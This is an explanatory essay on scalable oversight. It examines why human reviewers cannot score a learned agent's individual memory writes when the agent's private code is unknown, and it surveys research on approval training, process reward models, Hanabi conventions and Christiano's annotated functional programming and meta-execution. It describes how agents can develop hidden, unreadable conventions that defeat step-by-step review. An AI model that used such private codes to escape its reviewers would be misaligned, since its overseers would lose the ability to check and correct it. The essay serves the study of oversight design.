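# Why human reviewers struggle to judge a learned agent's internal state and its single actions, such as a memory write

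## Systems that learn to read and write memory

A learned agent is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts a large set of numbers until the program does well at some task. Nobody specifies the resulting procedure, and often nobody can say what it is. Many such agents store information as they work, much as a person doing long division jots down a remainder. The people who oversee an agent may have to score its steps one at a time, which is difficult when a step is internal. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at UC Berkeley, illustrated this difficulty in February 2016 with an agent that writes its current input to memory location 1724. Researchers had by then built small prototypes of agents that write to memory, and these are the easiest place to see what a memory write is.

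### The controller

The learned part of such a system is the *controller*. At each step it takes its current state and an observation, and produces a new state and an action:

$$(s_{t+1}, a_t) = f_\theta(s_t, o_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the *internal state*, the numbers that the controller carries from one step to the next and that nobody designed for people to read. The observation $o_t$ is what the controller receives from outside at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $\theta$ is the set of numbers that training adjusts. The same function runs at every step, so anything the controller needs later must be kept in the internal state or in *external memory*, storage outside the controller that it can read and write. A *memory write* is an action that stores something for the system's own later use.

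Kurach, Andrychowicz and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural Random-Access Machines*, printed the complete record of one small learned system as it copied a sequence. It has twelve memory cells, numbered 0 to 11, and four registers, which play the part of the internal state. Cell 0 holds the number 6, the address where the copy should begin. Cells 1 to 5 hold the sequence itself: 2, 10, 6, 8, 9. The first timestep sets up the registers. Three of the steps that follow look like this:

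| Timestep | Registers at the start | Read | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 5, 0, 1 | cell 1, which holds 2 | 2 into cell 6 |
| 4 | 0, 5, 1, 2 | cell 2, which holds 10 | 10 into cell 7 |
| 6 | 0, 5, 2, 3 | cell 3, which holds 6 | 6 into cell 8 |

The odd-numbered timesteps in between repeat the previous write. The fourth register holds the address to read from. The second holds 5, the distance between the original sequence and its copy, and adding the two values gives the address to write to. A circuit of fixed operations, such as addition and comparison, does the arithmetic, and the controller rewires the circuit as it runs.

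Kurach and colleagues trained the system only on pairs of inputs and correct outputs, with no examples of how to use the memory. It learned to keep a distance in its second register, and they worked out the registers' roles afterwards by examining the run. They also analysed the learned circuits by hand and confirmed that the copying procedure works on sequences of any length, given enough timesteps, although no training sequence had more than 15 elements.

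### How researchers made memory trainable

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, calculates how a slight change to each adjustable number would alter the error, then adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. This works only if the error changes smoothly as the numbers change. The choice of a single memory cell does not change smoothly, because there is nothing between cell 6 and cell 7, so gradient descent cannot calculate how a slight change in the choice would affect the error.

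Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, got around this by blurring the memory access. Their controller never picks one cell. It outputs a weight $w(i)$ for every cell $i$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and a read returns the weighted average of everything in memory:

$$r = \sum_i w(i)\, M(i)$$

A write first erases and then adds. With an erase vector $e$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, and a vector $a$ of new content, each cell changes as follows:

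$$M(i) \leftarrow M(i)\,[1 - w(i)\,e] + w(i)\,a$$

Suppose each cell holds a single number, cells 6 and 7 both hold 10, and the controller writes a 4 with weight 0.9 on cell 6, weight 0.1 on cell 7 and an erase value of almost 1. Cell 6 ends up at 4.6 and cell 7 at 9.4. The write is imprecise, but a slightly different weight would have given a slightly different result, which is all gradient descent requires. Training can then sharpen the weights until nearly all of the write goes to one cell.

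Two addressing methods together determine the weights. In content-based addressing, the controller emits a key, and cells whose contents resemble the key get more weight. Location-based addressing shifts the previous weights by some number of cells, so that the controller can move through memory in order.

Graves and colleagues trained the system to copy sequences of up to 20 random eight-bit vectors, then tested it on longer ones. It could still copy sequences much longer than 20, but at length 120 it duplicated one vector, which pushed every later vector back by one place. An LSTM, a standard network that can store information only in its internal state, failed soon after length 20. From the pattern of reads and writes, the researchers concluded that the system had learned roughly the procedure a programmer would write, which puts each input in the next free cell, returns to the start,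 and reads the cells back in order.

In another of their tasks, the system saw a list of items, then one of those items again, and had to produce the item that came next in the list. Graves and colleagues noticed that it wrote to memory even at the markers between items, where there was nothing to record. Further analysis suggested that each of these extra writes was a compressed summary of the item just seen. When the query came, the controller computed the same kind of summary, searched memory for a match and moved one cell along. The controller had thus learned to use the stored vectors as labels for finding items. Graves and colleagues did remark that memory reads and writes are usually easier to interpret than the internal state that a recurrent network carries from step to step.

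Blurred access has a price: every read and write touches the whole memory, so the cost grows with its size. Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, went back to discrete moves. Their controller works on tapes, and at each step it shifts its position on the memory tape by one cell or stays put. Gradient descent still taught it what to write. For where to go they used Reinforce, an algorithm that learns from trial and error: let the system run, see how much reward arrives, and make the actions that came before the reward more likely. The update follows this expression:

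$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a_t \mid a_{1:t-1}) \sum_{i=t}^{T} r_i\right]$$

The first factor is the direction that makes action $a_t$ more probable. The inner sum is the total reward from step $t$ to the end of the run, and it sets how far to move in that direction.

One of Zaremba and Sutskever's tasks forces the system to use memory. It must output a sequence in reverse but can only move forward through the input, so it has to store the whole sequence before it produces anything. It gets no direct learning signal while storing. The system learned this task, but only with a controller that had a built-in shortcut for copying symbols, and only when training began with very short sequences and worked up to longer ones. Without that graded start, it failed on sequences longer than about five symbols. It did not learn sorting or long addition, and Zaremba and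 Sutskever concluded that learning memory access this way is difficult.

Both designs have been superseded. Aleš (2016), in *Neural Turing Machines*, a report that shares its main title with the original paper, named two weaknesses of the blurred version. Unrolled step by step, a run is a very deep network, which is hard to train, and accessing the complete memory at every step does not scale. The agents in wide use today are built on language models, but like the prototypes, they have a learned controller that reads and writes a store according to conventions it picked up in training.

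### Rewarding the result or rewarding the step

Everything so far uses *end-to-end training*, which runs the system to the finish and rewards it for the result. No person looks at individual writes. If cells 6 to 10 hold the right numbers at the end, training reinforces whatever the controller did to get them there.

In *approval training*, a person, possibly with help from AI, acts as the *reviewer* and scores each step without seeing what it led to. Training then makes high-scoring steps more likely. In the copying example, the reviewer would see the situation at timestep 2 and the proposal to write a 2 into cell 6, and would have to score the proposal immediately. In the expression above, the reviewer's score for $a_t$ replaces the inner sum of later rewards. The controller therefore gains nothing from setting up a reward that arrives ten steps later, and any foresight in the training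 signal has to come from the reviewer.

MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") is a recent relative of this procedure. David Lindner, one of its developers, discussed it on the podcast AXRP (2025). Each step receives an immediate reward for results, which is often zero for the intermediate parts of a plan, plus an approval reward for how sensible people think the step is for the long term. Training maximises the sum of the two for the current step only. Unlike pure approval training, MONA keeps some reward for outcomes, but both rely on people to judge long-term consequences.

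### Tasks without an answer key

Copying, or reversing or sorting a list, would not be worth a reviewer's time. A few lines of code can check the final memory, and a few more could generate correct runs for the controller to imitate. Christiano was interested in tasks that have neither an automatic check nor correct runs to imitate, because the ordinary ways of training a system give no reliable signal there.

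*Scalable AI control*, an essay on Arbital, describes how training by human reward and training by imitation can each fail. Suppose a user rewards a learning system by pressing a button whenever it does a task well. Once the system plans parties better than the user does, the user can no longer tell a good plan from one that merely looks good, so the button rewards plans that look good. Imitation copies human limits, and it leaves a system with nobody to copy once it has surpassed its teachers. For example, a car that copies human driving also copies the few hundred milliseconds people need to react to brake lights, and no improvement in the learning method will remove the delay.

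In the same essay, Christiano guessed that people would probably be good at building AI that does what they want by the time they could build AI that does much of anything. He studied the unfavourable cases because work done in advance could make a difference there, not as a forecast. That seems a fair way to choose research problems, but the essay is therefore not evidence of how often such tasks come up in practice.

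The general problem is how to achieve *scalable oversight*, meaning supervision that stays reliable as systems take more steps, and harder ones, than people can check unaided. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) listed "scalable supervision" among five practical research problems and described it as the case of an objective that is too expensive to evaluate often. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addressed tasks too complicated for a person to evaluate directly, where a bigger budget for reviewers would not help by itself. An agent that makes thousands of memory writes an hour can raise both problems, because there may be too many writes to check and a reviewer may be unable to judge even one of them.

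### Memory in the agents of 2026

A present-day agent is typically a language model running in a loop. The model receives text and writes text, and some of what it writes is sent to tools that search the web, run code or edit files. The tools' output comes back as more text. The older terms still fit fairly well. The model is the controller, the incoming text is the observation, and the words and tool calls it produces are its actions. Developers mostly train the model by combining imitation of human text with rewards for results, and some now use reinforcement learning to train how it manages its own memory. Memory has changed the most, and it comes in three kinds.

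*Activations* are the numbers a neural network computes while it processes an input. Each of its many layers produces thousands of them for every word. The model stores some of them so that it can use its results from earlier words when it processes later ones, which makes activations the closest thing to the prototypes' internal state. They appear as long columns of decimals that nobody can read directly.

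The *chain of thought* is the text that a language model writes as working before it answers or acts. Like the registers in the copying example, it holds intermediate results, which the model reads back as input for the words that follow. It is usually in ordinary language, so a person can read it directly if the developer makes it available. Some developers show users a summary instead.

An agent's external memory is its stored notes. The agent may keep a file about a project, or add entries to a database, and return to them after the original conversation is gone. For example, it might write that the tests in a certain folder fail on Mondays because of a date error. People can open the file and read it. Larger collections often also have a search index, which stores a list of numbers for each note and finds the notes whose numbers best match those of the current query, much as content-based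 addressing worked in 2014. These numbers determine when a note is retrieved, and they are as unreadable as activations.

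## Why a single memory write cannot be judged on its own

In his post of 21 February 2016, Christiano gave two reasons why a reviewer would struggle to score an action such as "Write the current input to memory location 1724." First, the reviewer cannot read the controller's internal state or foresee the write's consequences. Second, the quality of the write depends on what the controller does later, especially how it treats the contents of location 1724 when it reads them back. That treatment is implicit in the controller's learned behaviour.

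These two difficulties need different remedies, though they are easy to confuse because both leave the reviewer unable to give a score. If the reviewer can't read the agent's state, better tools for reading it might solve the problem. *Policy dependence* means that a step's value depends on how the same system will behave afterwards, and it would remain even if the reviewer could see and understand every number in the state and the memory.

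### One bit in cell 1724

Suppose a system sees a bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. It stores a bit in cell 1724, the original disappears, and some time later the system must output the bit it saw. The reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. When it writes, the controller may store the bit it saw or the opposite bit. When it reads, it may copy the contents of the cell, invert them, or ignore the cell and guess. The chance of success is as follows:

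| | Later copies the cell | Later inverts the cell | Later ignores the cell and guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the bit | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Stores the opposite | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

A system might receive a 1 and write a 0 to memory. The reviewer can see the input, the memory cell and the number written to it, but still can't score the write. It is correct if the controller later inverts what it reads, but if the controller copies the value instead, the output will be wrong.

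In reinforcement learning, a *policy* $\pi$ is a system's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Let $x$ be the whole situation, including the internal state, the memory and the surroundings. The value of a write $w$ is the expected final reward $R$ if the system makes the write now and follows $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(x, w) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid x,\ w \text{ now},\ \pi \text{ afterwards}\right]$$

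Suppose the policy copies the cell with probability $p$ and inverts it otherwise. After the system has seen a 1, writing a 1 is worth $p$ and writing a 0 is worth $1-p$. The difference, $2p-1$, ranges from $+1$ to $-1$ as the reading behaviour changes, even though the situation and the write stay the same. A reviewer who doesn't know $p$ can only give both writes 1/2, which provides no training signal for choosing between them.

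The value of other actions in a long task, such as chess moves, also depends on what follows, but chess teachers can judge a single move by assuming good play afterwards. That assumption doesn't help a reviewer judge the bit in cell 1724, because every possible write has some later behaviour that makes it succeed. A reviewer who assumed the best continuation would rate a 0 stored for a 1 as correct, since the controller could invert it later, and would also rate a 0 stored for a 0 as correct, since the controller could copy it. A controller that always writes 0 would then get a perfect score on every write while storing no information.

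A reviewer also needs to know how the controller tends to write before treating a 1 in the cell as evidence about the input. *Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) describes learning agents that have a bit of external memory and can set or clear it as an action like any other. In one task, a cart shuttles between an unloading place and a loading place and cannot observe whether it is loaded. It can solve the task with one bit by setting the bit at the unloading place, driving right while the bit is set, clearing it at the loading place, and driving left while it is clear. It would do just as well if it swapped "set" and "clear" throughout. Peshkin and colleagues pointed out that one observation can correspond to several underlying situations, and that the policy determines how often each occurs. One can therefore measure the value of an observation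 under a policy only while running that policy.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *The act of remembering*, took up this line of work and used a formula in which the policy appears twice. For an observation $o$, which includes the contents of memory, and an action $a$:

$$q_\pi(o,a) = \sum_{s} P_\pi(s \mid o)\, q_\pi(s,a)$$

The sum runs over the underlying situations $s$ that the system cannot tell apart. $P_\pi(s \mid o)$ depends on the policy's past behaviour, because that behaviour produced the memory's current contents, and $q_\pi(s,a)$ depends on the policy's future behaviour.

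### Eight symbols and 40,320 codes

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a sender, who sees the state of the world but can only produce signs, and a receiver, who sees only the signs but can act. The sender's rule $f_S$ turns states into signs, and the receiver's rule $f_R$ turns signs into acts. The combined rule from states to acts is what matters to both. *Sender-Receiver Systems Within and Between Organisms* (Godfrey-Smith, 2013) extended this model to memory, treating it as a message from a present self to a later one. On Lewis's view, someone who knows both rules, and why they are as they are, knows everything about what the signs mean. A 0 in cell 1724 has no meaning apart from the two rules that use it.

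Suppose a system sees one of eight symbols, stores one of eight marks and must later output the symbol. Any code that assigns a different mark to each symbol works perfectly, as long as the system reverses the assignment when it reads the mark. There are $8! = 40{,}320$ such codes. If a reviewer sees the system store mark 5 for symbol 3, 5,040 of the codes agree with that choice, but the same number would have agreed with any other mark. Counting codes therefore gives the reviewer no reason to prefer one mark over another.

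A reviewer can eventually learn the code by following symbols from input to stored mark to correct output. Each new symbol reveals one pairing, so 120 codes remain possible after three symbols and only one after seven. But the reviewer has to watch runs to the end, which approval training rules out for the step being scored, and the code has to stay the same in the meantime.

The controller may also have no clean code for a reviewer to find. Barrett simulated senders and receivers that learned by very simple trial and error, where each success made the same choice more likely. The share of runs that failed to reach a perfect code was 9.6% with three symbols, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight. More capable learners may well do better, but a controller that is partway through training might still use one mark for two symbols. The value of storing that mark would then depend on which of the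 two symbols the controller tends to output when it reads the mark.

Lewis's model fits best where writing and reading are separate acts, as they are with a diary. Godfrey-Smith notes that many neuroscientists think the brain works differently, with memory mixed into the machinery that computes. The activations of a neural network look more like the brain in this respect, so a reviewer may have trouble even identifying which numbers are the message.

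### Fixing one code in advance

A reviewer can judge a single write, however, if the designers choose a code before training and hold the system to it. Suppose they decide that cell 1724 must contain the bit itself. The reviewer can then score the write without knowing how the cell will be read, by comparing the stored bit with the bit the system received. The reviewer can also score the later read without knowing how the cell was written, by comparing the output with the cell's contents.

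The same holds for eight symbols. Suppose the designers choose a code $c$. A write passes when the system stores $c(x)$ for symbol $x$, and a read passes when the system outputs $c^{-1}(m)$ for mark $m$. When both pass, the output is $c^{-1}(c(x)) = x$, which is correct. Any of the 40,320 codes works, as long as writing and reading use the same one.

These scores measure adherence to the code, which matches the value $Q^\pi$ only once the controller also reads by the code. Early in training, a controller might store the right bit and then invert it when reading. The write would get full marks even though the run fails, and the low score for the read would have to correct the fault. The reviewer therefore has to score reads as well as writes.

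Stored content has a *fixed semantics* if its meaning is set in advance and does not change with the controller's behaviour. Keeping the system's working state in ordinary language is one way to fix the semantics of content too varied for a table of codes. Fixing the semantics does not make the system worse in the one-bit and eight-symbol examples, because all the codes are equally good, but it can in other cases. A designer who fixed the Neural Turing Machine's code beforehand would have had to either anticipate or prevent its use of stored summaries as labels.

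### Telling the reviewer the current policy

Instead of fixing the code, one could leave the controller free and tell the reviewer how it currently behaves. In the one-bit example, a short message saying that the controller currently inverts what it reads would let the reviewer score every write correctly.

In a large system, the policy consists of millions or billions of adjustable numbers that nobody can summarise in a sentence. But without understanding these numbers, the reviewer can still run the system to completion many times from the situation just after the write and count the successes. Developers already do this to train *process reward models*, networks that estimate the chance that each step of a language model's reasoning will end in a correct answer. The method requires a way to recognise a correct answer. Without one, somebody must judge each finished result, so the reviewer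 is back to judging outcomes.

The reviewer could also learn about the policy by watching the system at work, and there is experimental evidence that people use what they learn this way. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain green cells. Participants scored every step on a scale from −50 to 50. Unknown to them, the dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two runs it walked straight through the green cells, took a needlessly long way round them, or took the shortest permitted route, depending on the participant's group. In the third run every dog took the long way round. The table gives the scores for the first step of that third run, which was identical in all three groups:

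| Earlier behaviour | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Walked through the green cells | 9.8 | 24 |
| Took the long way round | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers thus praised the same step when it improved on the dog's past behaviour and criticised it when it did not. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback is useful for training. They show that if a trainer's feedback equals either $Q^\pi$ or the amount by which an action improves on the learner's usual behaviour, learning converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. To give exactly that feedback, though, the trainer would need to see the learner's policy directly, and in practice trainers estimate it from the actions they see.

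Scoring a dog's step on a grid is much easier than scoring a write to a memory cell. Participants could see the dog's whole route and compare the new step with its past behaviour. To score a write, they would have had to predict how the learner would read it. The experiment is good evidence that people adjust their scores to the learner, but not that they could work out a hidden code.

Even a reviewer who knows the current policy perfectly faces a further problem, because training on the scores changes the policy. Suppose the controller stores the true bit 60% of the time and copies what it reads 45% of the time. Storing the opposite bit is the better write, since it succeeds in 55% of runs, and copying is the better way to read, since it succeeds in 60% of runs. Both judgements are correct, but if training acts on them fully and at the same time, the controller will always store the opposite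 bit and always copy, so every run will fail. New scores will then be higher for storing the true bit and for inverting what is read. If training acts fully on those scores too, every run will fail again, and the cycle will repeat indefinitely.

Small steps avoid this. If the two tendencies shift gradually and at the same rate, the tendency to store the true bit falls to just under 59% while copying becomes more common. Once copying passes 50%, storing the true bit is the better write, and the controller moves steadily towards a working code. In general, as Toro Icarte and colleagues explain, moving a policy towards the actions that currently look best also changes which situations lie behind each observation, and this effect is negligible only when the move is small. With small moves and accurate values, learning reaches a local optimum, which may not be the best policy available.

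A reviewer's score for a write is therefore valid only for controllers similar to the one that made the write. Developers who collected scores once and reused them throughout training would be assuming that the code doesn't change. A similar problem could arise after training if a developer replaces the model behind an agent and has the new model read the old notes.

Process reward models show a measurable version of this problem. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found that such models often overestimate the chance of success, particularly when a weaker language model does the work. They consider this unsurprising, because the chance of success depends on which model continues, and the scorer does not receive that information. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split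 the error into two parts. Let $r$ be the score of a partial solution, $q^{\pi_1}$ the true chance of success under the policy that produced the scorer's training data, and $q^{\pi_2}$ the true chance under the policy now in use:

$$r - q^{\pi_2} = (r - q^{\pi_1}) + (q^{\pi_1} - q^{\pi_2})$$

The first bracket is the scorer's own error. The second is the change in the true value when a different policy takes over, which would remain even if the scorer were perfect. In the one-bit example, a reviewer who expects the controller to copy the stored bit gives a score of 1 to storing the true bit. If the controller inverts the bit instead, the true value is 0, and the whole error is in the second bracket.

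Qiao and colleagues tested the two parts on math problems with images. When the policy stayed the same, the scorer's errors were scattered around zero on familiar types of problem and were much larger on an unfamiliar type. When a weaker model continued the solutions, the scores were too high on average, even on a type of problem the scorer had trained on.

This evidence is about reasoning steps in readable text, so it supports separating the two difficulties more than it supports any claim about memory. The effect is also milder than in the one-bit example. Park and colleagues point out that choosing the best of several candidates requires only ranking them correctly, and a weaker successor that lowers every candidate's chances may not change the ranking. In the one-bit example, changing from copying to inverting reverses the ranking.

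### Writes with a reader outside the system

A reviewer can judge some writes without knowing the controller's full policy, because something other than the controller will read them. In the copying example, a checker reads cells 6 to 10 when the run ends, and the task determines what those cells should contain. A reviewer who knows the task can approve "2 into cell 6" if they also know that the controller won't overwrite the cell later. By contrast, the 5 in the second register worked as a distance only because the controller used it as one. Today's agents make many writes that other software or people will read, such as edits to code that a compiler will process, entries in forms for other programs, and reports to people.

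An outside format gives stored content a minimum meaning, but the system may add more. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, for example, players cannot see their own cards and rely on limited hints from partners about colour and number. If a partner indicates that a card is green, the rules guarantee that it is green. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Off-Belief Learning* that if partners reveal a colour only when the card is safe to play, "green" also comes to mean "playable". Agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves tend to develop such conventions, which can differ unpredictably from one training run to the next. A controller that writes notes for its own later use is in much the same position, since training shapes both how it writes the notes and how it reads them.

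Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured the extra meaning. For every card played, they calculated the chance of failure given only what the rules guarantee, then compared it with how often such plays failed. Agents trained to take hints literally failed 1.57 percentage points less often than predicted. The gap rose to 21.68 points for agents trained to read progressively more into hints, and was 26.16 points for people playing online. The researchers caution that conventions are an interpretation of this gap, because a partner who tends to hint at playable cards would also produce one. The human players were also not typical, because they came from a community that teaches a system of conventions.

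Designers can train agents not to rely on hidden meanings, but with some loss of performance. Hu and colleagues train an agent as though every past action had come from some fixed policy. If that policy acts at random, a past hint conveys only its literal content. They proved that the method leads to a single policy for a given assumed policy, so separate training runs should in principle agree. The literal agents scored 20.92 out of 25 in Hanabi, while the most convention-reliant agents that Fukushima and Puphal studied averaged 24.16. Removing conventions one at a time may accomplish little. Fukushima and Puphal blocked several of the situations in which agents relied on conventions. The losses from blocking each situation separately added up to 0.77 points, but blocking them all together lowered the score by 1.84, because agents had made some of the blocked plays in other situations.

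### What a write says, whether it is true, and whether it is worth keeping

A reviewer who scores a write is answering three questions at once, and policy dependence affects each of them differently.

The meaning of a memory write depends on the code it is written in. If the controller can use its own code, the reviewer has to infer the meaning from the controller's behaviour, as with the 0 in cell 1724. If the code's meanings are fixed, the reviewer can look up what the write means, though it may also carry extra meaning of the kind Hanabi players add to their hints.

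Once the meaning of a write is settled, whether it is *true* depends on the world. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested agents on a small task with a cookie, a button and a force that pulls the agent downwards. The agent cannot observe the force, and it should press the button to switch the force off before heading for the cookie. One bit of memory can record whether the force is on. But an agent that is free to set the bit can record "off" before it has touched the button, which is clear in meaning but false, and then head for the cookie against the pull. Some writes are neither true nor false, because they are instructions to the system. Godfrey-Smith gives the example of a cox who calls the stroke for two rowers. The call only makes them row together and reports nothing about the world. A note that reads "try the other folder next" is also an instruction, and a reviewer can judge only whether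 it is good advice.

Whether the write is *worth keeping* is the difference between making it and leaving it out:

$$Q^\pi(x, \text{write}) - Q^\pi(x, \text{no write})$$

Suppose the controller stores the true bit, and would guess if the cell were empty. The write is then worth $+1/2$ if the controller later copies the bit, 0 if it ignores the cell, and $-1/2$ if it inverts the bit. A true statement in an agreed code can therefore do harm if the controller misreads it, and can be worthless if the controller ignores it.

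Toro Icarte and colleagues built a memory whose design settles the first two questions. At each step, the agent can only save its current observation or decline to, and when the memory is full, a new entry replaces the oldest. Every entry therefore records something the agent really observed. This restriction helped learning. Two standard algorithms could not reliably solve the cookie task with a free bit, but agents with one slot for a saved observation did well. In a set of corridor tasks, agents with six slots succeeded where a standard network with internal memory did no better than chance. For tasks in which the agent must remember its own actions, saving observations is not enough, so the researchers added the action to each saved entry.

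Even with such a memory, the agent must still choose which observations to save. The right choice depends on which ones it will use and which older entry it will lose, so it changes with the policy. Similarly, any programmer can read the agent's note about the folder whose tests fail on Mondays, and can check it by running the tests on a Monday and a Tuesday. But the note's value depends on whether the agent will work in that folder again, whether its search will return the note, and whether it will then act on it.

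## The case for memory in plain language with a fixed meaning

In the same February 2016 post, Christiano proposed that designers avoid the trouble with location 1724 by giving the memory a fixed meaning, storing ordinary language in it instead of bare numbers. He called the design *annotated functional programming*. In functional programming, a function computes a new value from its inputs and never alters an existing one. The annotations are phrases that describe each piece of data for a reader.

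### Counting a list with questions and answers

The data in this design are *terms*. A *constructor* builds a new term from existing ones and works like a phrase with gaps. "A list whose first element is ___ and whose remaining elements are ___" has two gaps, and "the empty list" has none. The controller can describe a list of any length by nesting these two phrases. It could not take in a large term all at once, so it works with a *view*, which shows part of the term and leaves the rest closed until the controller requests more.

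The controller's working state is a set of five to seven registers. Each register holds a pair, a query and the response to it, so every number in the state sits next to the question it answers. At each step the controller takes one of five actions:

- *No-op* does nothing.
- *Clear* empties a register.
- *Examine* opens up a closed part of a term.
- *Query* asks a new question. A fresh computation with its own registers works on the question, and its response goes into a register of the computation that asked.
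- *Return* ends the computation and hands back an answer.

Christiano's example was finding the length of a list. Suppose list A contains "ash" and "elm". The first computation starts with the question in one register, and each action before the last fills another:

| Action | Query | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Start | How many elements does list A have? | None yet |
| Examine | What is list A? | A list whose first element is "ash" and whose remaining elements are list B |
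| Query | How many elements does list B have? | 1 |
| Query | What is one more than 1? | 2 |
| Return | | 2 |

A second computation, which has no information about list A, counts the elements in list B. B contains "elm" followed by list C, so the second computation requests the number of elements in C. C is empty, so a third computation returns 0. The second computation then requests one more than 0 and returns 1. A thousand-element list would need no more registers than this one, because each computation handles a single element and passes on the rest.

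Suppose a reviewer has to score the final action, "return 2". The registers show that A consists of "ash" followed by B, that B has one element, and that one more than 1 is 2. The reviewer can therefore approve the answer without knowing how the system counted B or what it will do with the 2. A controller that privately used "1" to mean "two elements" would get a low score for writing something false, even if it always translated the number back correctly.

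### Why correct steps add up to a correct answer

The main attraction of the design is *locality*, meaning that if each step looks correct and useful on its own, the final answer is correct. The argument starts at the bottom of the tree of questions. The computation that read list C had no sub-questions, so the reviewer could see everything its answer relied on, and a reviewer who makes no errors would have approved only a correct answer. The computation above it therefore relied only on information that was both visible and true, so an error-free reviewer would have approved only a correct answer there too. The same reasoning applies at every level up to the original question.

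The argument assumes that the answers to subquestions are correct and that the reviewer makes no errors. Early in training, those answers will often be wrong, but the resulting errors are easy to trace. If the second computation wrongly reports that B has five elements, the first will return 6. The reviewer should approve that step, because 6 follows from what the registers hold, and give the low score to the computation that miscounted B.

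Correctness ensures that any answer the system gives is right, but steps must also be useful to ensure that it gives one. For example, a controller could try to find the length of list A by sending the question "How long is list A?" to a fresh computation, which could send the same question to another. No step would contain a false statement, but the system would never produce an answer.

Judging usefulness still depends partly on the policy, since a question wastes effort if the controller cannot answer it or will ignore the reply. But the reviewer can now assume sensible behaviour afterwards, as a chess teacher does when judging a move. In the one-bit example, some later behaviour could make any stored bit useful. When the words have a fixed meaning, no sensible later behaviour makes a false answer useful, so the reviewer can reject it outright.

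The condition about reviewer errors is much harder to meet. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves 1% of steps and a single bad step spoils the result. If the errors are independent, a 100-step computation comes out right only 37% of the time. A majority vote of three reviewers on each step would raise this to 97%, but only if the reviewers do not tend to make the same mistakes.

A machine with freely rewritable memory lacks locality, so even a perfect reviewer cannot judge a write on its own. Suppose one part of a program keeps a running total in cell 3, and another part uses cell 3 as scratch space. Each write makes sense for the part that makes it, but the scratch writes overwrite the total. To approve a write to cell 3, the reviewer would have to know every other part of the program that might read the cell and what value each one needs there. In annotated functional programming, clearing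 a register can waste time by losing information the computation still needs, but it cannot change an answer that another computation depends on.

### Meta-execution, where nothing is overwritten

Christiano later extended the idea into a scheme called *meta-execution*, which combines many copies of a competent agent with good values into a more capable agent. The copies together carry out the decision procedure by answering a long series of small questions about what should happen next, so no single copy has to make the whole decision.

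The basic object is a *message*, which consists of text and pointers. A pointer is a reference to another message or to an agent. Christiano marked pointers with colours in square brackets, so the question that starts the process can read "what should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" The state may be enormous, but the copy that receives the question sees only this sentence and the two pointers. It can then do four things:

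1. Follow a pointer and look at the message behind it.
2. Create a new copy of the agent.
3. Send a message to an agent and read the reply.
4. Finish by composing a reply to whoever asked.

When the first copy replies, the system has to turn that message into an action, so it asks more questions. It asks what string of characters the agent should output, then what the first character is, and so on, using only yes-or-no questions if necessary. It then asks what state the agent should end up in. That answer needs no conversion because the agent's state is itself a message.

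This has the same form as the controller in the first section, except that a memory write is now an answer to a question. If the agent discovers that some tests fail on Mondays, it might answer "everything in [red], and also that the tests in this folder fail on Mondays". A reviewer can ask whether this is true and whether it would help a successor, as they would with a note one colleague leaves for another.

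Messages never change. If a copy asks for the list [purple] in sorted order, the reply may be that the sorted version is [black], and [purple] still refers to the unsorted list. A new message can point to parts of old ones, so the system can represent a small change without copying everything. Agents don't change either. When agent A answers a question, the system keeps A and adds a second agent, A′, which remembers the exchange. A follow-up question can go to A′, and a question that the exchange shouldn't affect can go to A. A reviewer can therefore return to the exact situation in which an agent took a step.

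To make sure the process ends, Christiano added a budget. The first agent might receive a billion operations. Looking at a message or sending one uses one operation, and an agent that sends a question must hand over some of its budget for the reply. An agent that runs out has to answer immediately, though it may answer that it needs more.

He forbade changes to existing messages because nobody can say in general when a program "should" change part of its memory. Each program that rewrites memory comes with its own expectations about what each part is for. The agents in meta-execution would need those expectations from the outset, and the designers would have to find one set that suits every task. Questions and answers avoid this problem because people already have a working sense of what makes an answer accurate and helpful. An agent that never overwrites anything only has to work out what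 to reply and doesn't need to know who else is using an object.

The argument is good but may be slightly overstated. People share records that change, such as calendars and account books, and everyone knows what an entry means and when to replace it. Designers could give an agent a calendar with the same rules, and a reviewer could check entries against them. This approach would be less general, because each new kind of record needs its own rules. Christiano claimed only that he saw no equally simple alternative, not that he had ruled out every other one.

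Christiano summed up meta-execution as annotated functional programming plus HCH, an idealised tree of people who answer questions by putting subquestions to one another, plus "a level of indirection". Donovan, a reader on the forum LessWrong, found the indirection confusing. He guessed that without it the tree would begin with the particular question somebody wants answered, instead of the general question of what the agent should do. He also wondered whether it serves mainly to make the system more secure. The general question also covers memory, because a decision about what an agent should do includes its next state, whereas a particular question such as "How long is this list?" leaves open what the agent should remember afterwards.

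### Imprecise words and expensive steps

One objection is that ordinary language does not have a fixed meaning. Suppose one computation needs the most populous city in a list but requests the "largest", and another returns the largest by area. The first then treats that city as the most populous. A reviewer who looks at each step separately may find nothing wrong with either, yet the result is false. Locality fails here without any private code, because "largest" has two ordinary senses.

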